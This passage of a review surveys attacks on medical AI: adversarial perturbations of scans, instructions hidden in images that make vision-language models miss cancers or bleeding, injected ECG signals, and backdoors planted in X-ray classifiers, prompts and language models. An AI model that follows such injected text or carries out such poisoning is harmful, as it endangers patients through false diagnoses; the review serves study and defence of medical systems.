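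Universal patterns transferred poorly between networks. Those that Hirano and colleagues built on Inception V3 changed the labels other networks gave to about 45% of skin images, 10% of X-rays and 2% of scans, and the targeted patterns had almost no effect. Changes calculated for individual images can transfer better, but the target model has to resemble the substitute model used to calculate them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues on diabetic retinopathy, in which images altered to fool one convolutional network cut the accuracy of another by 45%, but that of a hybrid system built around detecting lesions by only 0.6%.

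*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of transfer in medical imaging, but its results are harder to interpret. It combined four convolutional networks and three vision transformers with seven attacks, five budgets and four sets of images (tissue slides, skin, retinas and chest X-rays), for 3,500 combinations in all. It tested transfer among the convolutional networks and among the transformers, but not between the two types. Transferred attacks succeeded 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks and 91% to 93% of the time between transformers. Combining gradients from several substitute models raised the overall rate from about 81% to 92%.

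The paper's main argument is that success rate alone is a poor measure of an attack. Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255, which is nearly invisible, to 32/255, which is plainly visible, increased the transfer rate between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Across all combinations, success had almost no correlation with how much the image had changed. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore pose very different threats, because a radiologist would see one and miss the other.

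The curve is probably flat for a simpler reason, which strengthens their case. Curl and colleagues did not train the networks on the medical images, and they do not report accuracy on unaltered ones. They count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer is wrong afterwards. A model that guesses among nine tissue types is already wrong about 89% of the time, so the attack may explain little of an 80% or 90% success rate. For the same reason, the higher rates for transformers are weak evidence that transformers are easier to fool. A success rate can be interpreted only alongside the error rate without an attack, the visibility of the change and the direction of the errors.

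### Why medical classifiers looked more fragile

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues tested whether medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. They trained ResNet-50 models on the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues and varied the maximum change to each pixel from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, or one brightness level, PGD cut accuracy to zero on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. At 0.3/255, it still cut accuracy on X-rays to 0.6%. A change that small would be lost in an ordinary file that stores whole brightness levels, so the 0.3/255 result shows the model's sensitivity rather than a usable attack.

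The researchers compare these results with ImageNet, where attacks often need a perturbation budget above 8/255. The comparison isn't quite fair because the ImageNet figure is for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular label out of 1,000, while the medical attacks only had to produce any wrong label. Some of the gap must come from that difference.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest. The first is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, and maps of the gradient showed that larger areas of some medical images could affect the output. They call this a partial explanation because some everyday photographs also have complex textures. They consider the size of the networks more important. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object and has far more capacity than a yes-or-no question about a retina requires. When the researchers gradually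 altered a medical image, the model's loss rose very steeply, which means that a small change is enough to produce a wrong answer. Around everyday photographs, the loss stayed fairly flat.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested four compact models, and accuracy fell sharply for all of them under both single-step attacks and PGD, which suggests that excess size is not the whole problem. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) supports another explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, that models learn patterns that are useful but brittle. Ordinarily trained models scored at most 0.04% under attack, while adversarially trained models scored 57% to 74%. The adversarially trained models also did better in most cases on data from a different source, with 61% accuracy on retinal scans, for example, compared with 28% for ordinarily trained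 models.

Ma and colleagues were surprised to find that attacks on these fragile models were also easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the numbers inside the network instead of on the image, and the best detectors separated altered from normal images with an AUROC above 0.98. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. An unaltered medical image activates a small part of the network's internal map, mostly around the lesion. The attacks shifted that activity to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which made the altered images easier to distinguish. They add that an attack concentrated on the diseased area might evade the detector while still fooling the model.

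### Attacks on image tokenizers

Many newer medical systems convert images into sequences of units called tokens, as language models do with text. A typical image tokenizer describes each small region with a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The resulting codes can go to a decoder, which rebuilds a picture for an ordinary classifier. They can also go straight to a classifier, or to a language model that answers questions about the image. Many products may use the same tokenizer, and developers often publish its weights.

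Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images, with 256 images of each type. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the main budget of 2/255 equals one brightness level.

When the attacker knew the correct diagnosis and the classifier, the AUROC for rebuilt pictures fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.013 or less with every tokenizer. The same attack did much less harm to classifiers that read the codes directly, which still scored 0.74 to 0.78. A second attack needed only the tokenizer's public weights, not the diagnosis or the classifier. It changed each region's numbers enough to switch its codebook entry. The rebuilt pictures remained usable, but with the MedITok tokenizer, the AUROC of the classifier that read the codes fell from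 0.919 to 0.239. A developer who tested only one of these routes could easily conclude that the system was safe.

The damage came from pushing the numbers far past the point where a code changed. In a control attack that stopped pushing as soon as a code changed, about 99% of MedITok's codes changed, yet the AUROC stayed at 0.868.

MedITok has the same design as UniTok but was trained on medical images instead of general ones. Of the four tokenizers, MedITok was the most accurate on unaltered images and the most fragile under the second attack, which lowered UniTok's AUROC only to 0.721. Loughzali and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive, because the two tokenizers may differ in other parts of their training.

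They also tried the second attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and, in this test, used MedITok to process them. With pixel changes limited to four brightness levels and 20 images from each dataset, only 1% of its answers remained correct, against 98% under the control attack. It labelled a healthy retina as having advanced retinopathy and a malignant lesion as benign. But it also described a chest X-ray and a retina as the abdomen, "showing the liver". Any clinician would notice that, so not every wrong answer is a misdetection. The attacker also could not choose which error would occur.

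### Attacks that redraw the X-ray

The attacks described so far add something to the pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues instead had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, redraw the whole X-ray. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise, guided by a text prompt. Their program compresses the X-ray, adds noise, and has the generator remove it with the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a placeholder and not a real word. The program calculates how the classifier's error depends on the numbers that represent the prompt, adjusts those numbers, and redraws the X-ray until the classifier gets it wrong. The attack doesn't cap the change to each pixel, but it uses separate measures of similarity to keep the new picture close to the original.

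For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC of three classifiers fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. When the classifiers looked for many diseases at once, it fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. These scores are close to guessing, whereas PGD fully reversed the rankings in 2018. Pal and colleagues report that their method beat PGD, but their version of PGD lowered one classifier's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745. PGD has done much more damage elsewhere, so they probably ran a weak version of it.

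The new images look more natural. A clinician who compared the originals with the redrawn versions gave the same reading for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. In the remaining quarter or so of the multi-disease set, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease. That would be image tampering, and the classifier's new answer might be a fair reading of the altered image. The attack used the target model's gradients, and the researchers have not tested whether the images fool other models.

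### Instructions hidden in the image

A vision-language model accepts images and text and replies in text. It can read writing inside an image, so an attacker can write an instruction there. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no gradients or substitute model.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) tested four models released in 2024 on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including pictures of melanomas, liver scans and tissue slides. Each of the 594 attacks in effect told the model to report a healthy organ. The instruction appeared in the text of the request, in the image, or in an image just before it. The table gives the share of cancers each model missed.

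| Model | Without an attack | With a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models were unreliable even without an attack, and 18 images is a small sample. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not test whether an instruction would make a model report a cancer that was not there.

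People can notice clearly visible text, so the researchers also wrote it very small or in a colour close to the background. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed this faint text about as often as the clearly visible text. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with the visible text and 14% with the faint text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for images in general: the better the text blends into the picture, the less reliably the model reads and follows it.

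### Whether larger and newer models are harder to fool

Newer classifiers and tokenizers do not appear to be harder to fool unless their developers trained them against attacks. Some newer vision-language models resist attacks better than older ones, but none that researchers have tested is safe.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on two generations of Google's Gemini, using the same 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy for both, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a polyp. It also tests the same attacks on two other models.

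| Model | Accuracy without an attack | False statement in the request | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept far more of its accuracy than its predecessor and occasionally output a warning that the text did not match the video. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out a year earlier. False text made all four models both miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made o4-mini-high worse.

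Pixel attacks also transfer to large commercial models, though less well than to small open ones. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four versions of CLIP, a freely available network that matches pictures to captions, to alter 1,000 medical images. They changed only patches of background outside the diseased area, by up to 16/255. They scored each attack by combining how much the diagnosis changed, as judged by a language model, with how similar the two images were. The attack scored 0.67 on InternVL, an open model, 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, a medical model that reasons before it answers. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. The commercial models' lower scores could also partly reflect differences from CLIP that outsiders can't examine.

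An attacker with full access to a model still does great damage. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), PGD cut the accuracy of vision-language models with ordinary medical training to about 25%, while models trained on attacked images held up well. Medical training alone has mixed effects. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested accidental changes to images instead of attacks, and the medical models lost less than 20% on questions about images, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet *Med-R2* (2026) reports that smaller and medically specialised models did especially badly on misleading questions, and concludes that neither size nor specialisation alone explains the weakness.

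The newest general model in these experiments is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 still performed significantly worse when a medical image came with misleading information, especially a false caption. More capable models can even be easier to attack. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), which used everyday pictures, found that hidden text worked particularly well against large models, probably because they are better at reading it and following instructions.

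## Manipulation at the sensor, before an image is stored

Nearly all the experiments described so far changed an image after a camera had recorded it. An attacker can instead interfere with the patient's skin, the lens or the sensor's electronics. This requires no change to the stored file, so checks for later editing, including a digital signature added by the camera, will not detect it.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, explain why cryptography cannot prevent manipulation at the sensor. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as light into a voltage, which a converter turns into numbers. Cryptography can protect the numbers, but the electronics cannot determine what produced the voltage.

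### Ink on the skin

Doctors use gentian violet, a purple ink, to mark skin before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes how the ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions before and after marking the skin with ink. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to show only the lesion.

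| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink lowered specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, more than tripling the false alarms. The AUROC fell much less, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed most of the problem. Ink raised the scores in general, so melanomas still mostly ranked above moles, but many moles now scored above the unchanged threshold.

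The network also did better on cropped pictures than on pictures that had never had any ink. Cropping must therefore have removed something else that caused errors, so comparing the same lesion with and without ink is a better test of the ink's effect.

This effect was unintentional. The researchers suspect that the network learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma because many melanomas in the training images had ink around them. Someone who knew this could exploit it with a pen, for example to get a diagnosis that justified a procedure. The experiment revealed no way to make the network miss a melanoma. Ink hid none of them, and the network flagged the one it had previously missed once there was ink around it. A dermatologist who saw the picture would recognise the ink, but surgical ink is so common that it might not arouse suspicion.

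Poor photography is another accidental cause of error. *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow* (2020) added simulated motion blur and shot noise, a kind of graininess, to recorded skin images, and the classifier did worse. The paper calls the altered images adversarial examples, but a shaky hand can produce much the same blur. An attacker could therefore pass blur off as an accident, but could not easily choose which wrong answer it would cause.

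Phone apps lack most of the supervision that a clinic provides, since the user controls the skin, the light and the camera. Dermatology Times reports that a 2026 search found 38 apps that use AI to detect skin cancer. Of 420 dermatology apps of all kinds, only 2% had a reported CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European requirements. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk, so a deliberate false negative would be hard to notice.

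### Patterns on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) set out to fool a classifier about every object of a certain type by altering the camera instead of the objects. They did this with stickers on a real camera, though the classifiers recognised general objects, not diseases. Like a universal perturbation, one sticker can work on many pictures, so the attacker needs to reach the camera only once. The attacker also needs no access to the clinic's network.

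Finlayson and colleagues suggested fixing an adversarial patch to a lens, but the patches they tested were sharp patterns pasted into image files, and these would probably not work on a lens. A camera focused on a mole or a retina can't also focus on its own lens, so a pattern there appears as a blur across part of the picture. The attacker would need a pattern that still misleads the model after blurring, so it couldn't rely on fine detail.

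Normal quality control is another obstacle. A sticker on the lens leaves a smudge in the same place on every picture. The smudge looks like dirt, so someone cleaning the lens could end the attack without knowing it. In a retinal screening system, the software that checks image quality might reject the photographs. The sticker also affects everyone the clinic photographs until somebody removes it, so it is more useful for shifting a clinic's overall results than for falsifying a particular patient's.

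### False signals in the wires

Experiments have also tested sensor manipulation on real heart monitors. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through pads on the skin. The signal is only about a thousandth of a volt, and the wires that carry it can act as antennas, so a nearby transmitter can induce a voltage of similar size in them. Such small changes mostly don't affect digital circuits, which work at a volt or more, but the ECG machine's amplifier magnifies them along with the heart signal. Filters can remove frequencies that the heart doesn't produce, but they can't block a false heartbeat that uses the same frequencies as a real one without blocking the real one too.

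If *s*(*t*) is the true signal at time *t* and *m*(*t*) is the injected one, the machine records

*s*′(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)

When *m* is much larger than *s*, the machine in effect records only what the attacker sends.

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested a sensor attack on a physical ECG machine. They connected the machine to a patient simulator, a device that generates the electrical signals of a chosen heart condition. They set the simulator to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient has no pulse, and then transmitted an imitation of a steady heartbeat. After a minute or two, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute.

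The set-up favoured the attacker. The transmitter was weak, so the researchers left two of the machine's leads disconnected and placed them within 5 cm of the antenna. On a ward, those leads would be attached to the patient. The printout still showed the fibrillation, with the false beats visible in one part of it, so a clinician who read the trace as well as the number could have caught the error. A patient in that condition would also be unconscious, which would be another sign that the reading was wrong.

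Foo Kune and colleagues also tested implanted heart devices, which pace the heart or shock it when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In open air, false signals from 1 to 2 metres away could stop the pacing or trigger shocks. When the devices and their leads were in salt water, which is closer to conditions inside a body, the range dropped below 5 cm. This is a reason to distrust attack distances measured only in air.

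Attackers can target sensors with sound and light as well as radio. *Wicked Bizarre Physics of Sensor Security*, a lecture by Fu, who also worked on *Ghost Talk*, covers such attacks. A 2019 survey of the field by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found that all the openly reported attacks had taken place in laboratories. Most of the experiments had recorded only whether a device misbehaved, not how precisely the attacker could control its reading. That precision matters a great deal for misdetection, because a garbled trace is visibly wrong and someone will repeat the test.

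### Electrocardiograms altered by calculation

A subtler attacker would keep *m* small and calculate it so that a classifier misreads a trace that still looks right to a doctor. Two research groups worked out how to do this in 2019, using recordings from the same public collection of 8,528 single-lead ECGs, each up to about a minute long. Smartwatches take single-lead ECGs, often with no clinician present, and there are no other leads on which the true rhythm might show.

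PGD, the stepwise attack on images, works badly here. It moves neighbouring points up or down by fixed amounts, which is invisible in a picture but gives a line graph square steps that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, therefore smoothed the change before adding it:

*x*′ = *x* + ⅕ ( δ ∗ *K*₁ + δ ∗ *K*₂ + … + δ ∗ *K*₅ )

Here *x* is the original recording and δ (delta) is the raw change. Each *K* is a set of bell-shaped weights, and ∗ replaces each point of δ with a weighted average of the points around it. The widest average covers 19 points, or about a sixteenth of a second. The program adjusts δ with PGD to find a change that still fools the network after smoothing.

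The target was a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition on this collection and was right 88% of the time. The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. Recordings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, counted as successes only if the network called them normal. For the other recordings any wrong label was enough, so 74% is not the rate at which the attack hid disease.

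Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged that both traces showed the same class of rhythm in an average of 246.5 pairs. When Han and colleagues asked them to pick out the altered trace in each pair, they were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smoothed version. Guessing would give 50%. A clinician at work would find this harder because they would have no original for comparison.

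To use such a change on a living patient, an attacker would have to deliver it through the sensor, where it could not arrive exactly as calculated. Results from Han and colleagues suggest that it may still work. They made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misread all of them. Across all the altered recordings, the network still misread the noisy versions for 87.6%.

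The other comes from *ECGadv*, in which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed an attack meant to work on a real ECG machine. They had no patient simulator, so they could not test it on a machine, but they imitated several of the difficulties using recordings. An attacker would not know exactly when the recording began, so they tried 200 random shifts in the timing of the false signal. They also passed the signal through the kinds of filter that ECG machines use. Finally, they calculated each signal from one person's recording and tested it on 100 others with the same type of rhythm. When the signal lasted for the full 30 seconds, it produced the label they wanted at least 97% of the time for every combination of true and false label.

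Shortening the signal made the attack much less effective in most cases. It mattered less when the attacker wanted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, probably because the network labels a whole recording that way if any stretch of it looks irregular. By the same logic, hiding a real arrhythmia would take longer, since the attacker would have to cover all of it. An attacker who must stay close to the patient for half a minute is more likely to be discovered than one who needs five seconds.

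It is less clear how visible these signals are. Chen and colleagues showed three cardiologists traces with changes tailored to each recording, and the cardiologists gave every one the same diagnosis as its original. They judged rhythm by the spacing of the peaks and took the small wiggles between them for instrument noise. But they were not shown the reusable signals, which the program kept above a minimum size so that they would work on other people. The simulation also left out the distortion that the body, the cables and distance would add. An attack on a patient would have to deliver a refined signal physically. *Ghost Talk* had put only a crude signal into a real machine, and *ECGadv* put its refined signal into a file.

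Accidental interference on an ECG already causes errors by both clinicians and software, according to *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. Staff who are used to this interference may mistake an attack for a loose lead. But they may also record the ECG again, and then the attacker has to succeed twice.

### Glucose monitors and the SAMD analysis

A glucose monitor can harm a patient faster than a camera can, because its readings may set a drug dose. Hallajiyan and colleagues use a glucose monitor as the worked example for SAMD. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar every few minutes and sends the reading to a phone, which passes it to a model on a remote server. The model calculates an insulin dose, and the phone displays it or sends it to a pump. A falsely high reading could lead to an insulin overdose.

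Someone could falsify a glucose meter's reading at the sensor or on its way to the phone. Hallajiyan and colleagues cite research in which radiation from mobile phones made home glucose meters less accurate. The effect was accidental, but it suggests the sensors are open to interference. They also cite work on intercepting Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between meter and phone. Encryption and authentication can protect that link, but they can't correct a reading that was already false when the sensor produced it.

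SAMD searches for such openings in three steps. It first picks out technologies, such as an operating system or a type of wireless link, that are named in a device's public documents. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the newest entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, and a language model selects those that might let someone insert false data. A language model then uses a separate prompt to write an attack scenario in five stages, from gathering information to the effect on the patient. The table gives the results for the five devices, all cleared by the FDA.

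| Device | Purpose | Flaws SAMD selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic retinopathy | 22 | 17 | 13 of 17 |
| KIDScore D3 | Scores embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Reads pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 of 8 |

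SAMD retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch, and three of those had severe or critical ratings in the catalogue. All but one dated from 2025, partly because the search took the newest entries first. Older flaws may matter just as much in clinics that rarely update their equipment.

The paper reports an accuracy of 95.3% for the scenarios. This is the average of the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's seventeen. Of the 36 scenarios in total, 32 (89%) were correct, and all four failures concerned IDx-DR. Two other language models evaluated the scenarios, and both had to accept every step. They checked whether each scenario was consistent with the device and the flaw, but nobody carried out any of the scenarios.

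In one loosely reasoned scenario for IDx-DR, an intruder enters the clinic's network, takes over a program for viewing DICOM files and alters the camera's exposure settings in the image data, and IDx-DR then misgrades the eye. The scenario leaves out how changing a setting would alter pixels that the camera had already recorded. The danger is still real, because an intruder with that much control could change the pixels directly.

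SAMD's list of places to check is incomplete for sensors because the tool found no information on susceptibility to electromagnetic interference in the public documents for any of the five devices. Manufacturers keep many technical details confidential, and a catalogue of software flaws is unlikely to describe how a camera or an electrode behaves near a transmitter, so someone would have to test the equipment itself.

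## Models corrupted during training or afterwards

The skin cancer network that treated surgical ink as a sign of melanoma probably learned to do so by accident, but someone could teach a network a similar false association on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants.

Attacks on images and sensors feed false input to a model that works as its developers intended. A poisoned model can give a false result even for a genuine image with a valid signature from the camera. The fault is in the model's weights, so every hospital that installs the model is exposed to it.

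The crudest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker gives many training images the wrong diagnosis. This tends to make the model worse overall, so ordinary testing can reveal it. A backdoor is more useful for misdetection. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a mark added to the image file or an object in front of the camera. It can also be a feature that some patients already have, in which case nobody has to alter their images.

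### A backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted backdoors in a pneumonia classifier to test ways of finding them. The training set was a public collection of 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, of which 1,214 were normal and the rest showed pneumonia.

In the lightest attack, Tamang took 1% of the training images (about 47), all pneumonia cases, drew a white square three pixels wide near the bottom right corner of each, and changed their labels to "normal". Tamang then trained a small neural network on the whole collection in the usual way, for ten passes. The imagined attacker could change some of the data but not the training program.

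Training adjusts the weights θ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) over the clean images + Σ *L*(θ, *B*(*x*), "normal") over the poisoned images

The symbols are the same as for PGD, and *B*(*x*) is the image *x* with the square added. The sum over the clean images is small when the network classifies the lungs correctly. The sum over the poisoned images is small only if the network outputs "normal" for lungs with pneumonia, which it can do most easily by responding to the square.

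A simplified calculation shows how one model can do both. Suppose the lungs of a typical pneumonia patient add 3 to the score *z*, while the square subtracts 6 when it is present. The patient then scores 3 without the square, giving a 95% probability of pneumonia, and −3 with it, giving 5%. The backdoor does not change the result for any image that lacks the square.

The table gives averages over five training runs.

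| Training images poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Pneumonia images with the square that the model called normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 75.6% | 100.0% |

The square had almost no effect on the unpoisoned model, so it doesn't hide pneumonia by covering part of the lung. The drop in accuracy at 10% comes mostly from one run that reached only 46.8%, for reasons Tamang could not establish. The other four averaged 82.8%, still below the unpoisoned model's accuracy. An attacker who poisons more data than necessary therefore risks exposing the attack.

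These images are far smaller than the ones clinical software reads. Anyone who looked would see the square, but it might not seem strange, since X-rays often carry a bright letter marking the patient's left or right side. Tamang added the square to the files digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a piece of metal taped to a patient's chest would have the same effect.

### Why held-out test images miss a backdoor

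Developers normally test a model on held-out images, which they set aside before training. If none of these images contains the trigger, the test won't activate the backdoor. Adding more images, including images from another hospital, helps only if some of them contain the trigger.

The corrupted model can even score higher than a clean one on the developers' test. Suppose the developers set aside their test images after the attacker has poisoned the collection, so that 10 of 1,000 test images have both the square and the false label. A clean model would call those ten pneumonia and be marked wrong on each. The backdoored model would match the false labels and score about one percentage point higher.

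*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with label flipping on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time. At poisoning rates of up to 20%, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 for clothing. The models included linear classifiers and random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks. The backdoor worked almost perfectly on the random forests, which were the most accurate models on clean images.

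### Backdoors in models that hospitals adapt or share

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on a large set of medical images and their captions. It can classify an X-ray by comparing it with the name of each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest match. To adapt the model with less computation, a developer can leave its weights unchanged and learn only a "prompt", which here means a short series of numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis rather than a written instruction.

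In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in these prompts. They used 32 training images per diagnosis, poisoned 5% of the data, and adjusted the prompt and the trigger together. The trigger combined a faint pattern across the whole image, limited to 8/255 per pixel, with a 24-pixel-wide patch in the bottom left corner. The researchers describe the pattern as imperceptible, but a person might still notice the patch. The table gives the results for two models on three collections of chest X-rays.

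| Model | X-ray collection | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

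The figures for clean prompts come from an earlier paper, so differences of a few points may only reflect the set-up. MedCLIP's fall of 11 points on the MIMIC X-rays is larger, and a hospital with a clean prompt for comparison might notice it. Some of these models are too inaccurate for clinical use even without an attack. On tissue slides, the attack had success rates between 82% and 98% against two other models.

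Five percent of so few training images is only a handful. But the attacker in this experiment also ran the training, and so had much more control than Tamang's attacker. Khan and colleagues consider two situations. In one, a hospital sends clean data to a company that returns a backdoored prompt. In the other, someone posts a backdoored prompt online for others to download.

A downloaded prompt may be used with a different model from the one its maker used. When Khan and colleagues moved the prompt and trigger from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack's success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points. In the other direction, the attack became much weaker. On one collection of tissue slides, the attack worked almost as well after the move, but accuracy on clean images fell substantially, so a hospital might discard the prompt before it did any harm.

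Hospitals can also train a model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. *Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors planted by a participant. With the standard method of combining weights, the attack's success rate reached 99.93% on images of colon tissue and 100% on images of kidney cells. A method that keeps part of each hospital's model private reduced the rate to zero on abdominal scans but remained highly vulnerable on the kidney cell images.

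### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Large collections would offer some protection if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of them, because one per cent of a million X-rays is 10,000 images, which is a lot for one person to falsify unnoticed. They would offer very little if a fixed number of poisoned images were enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to install a backdoor in general language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish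 after a trigger phrase, which is far from a believable false diagnosis. However, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests.

The simplified X-ray model suggests why. An image without the square doesn't change the square's weight, so adding a million clean images wouldn't undo the effect of the poisoned ones. In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, and clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found when they continued training on clean text.

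In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) applied the argument to medicine. They reviewed 41 earlier studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise medical AI, whatever the size of the training set. They carried out no attacks themselves and reported none on a health system.

| Type of model | Medical use | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
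|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70–95% |
| Vision transformer | Reading medical images | 200–400 | 65–85% |
| Language model | Clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% |
| Language model trained on human feedback | Decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% |
| Language model with federated training | Use across several hospitals | 250 | At least 60% |
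| Agent trained by trial and error | Scheduling | 150–300 | 65–80% |

The ranges in the two imaging rows are more exact than the evidence behind them justifies. Abtahi and colleagues mostly cite general computer vision research for them, and their source for vision transformers is a 2018 paper, published two years before that design appeared. Tamang's backdoor needed only about 47 images, so 100 is not a minimum. But those 47 images made up 1% of a small collection, so we can't tell whether the attack worked because of their number or their share. To find out, someone would have to plant the same number of poisoned X-rays in collections of very different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

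Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned models on answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary tests. GPT-4o recommended an MRI scan for 45.5% of patients after training on clean answers and for 97.0% after training on poisoned ones. The effect grew with the share of poisoned data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. The researchers conclude that this kind of attack requires a substantial number of poisoned examples.

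The two findings may be compatible. The poisoned answers taught GPT-4o to give bad advice to patients in general, so every clean answer in the training data contradicted them. With a backdoor trigger, the clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones, so the model can fit both.

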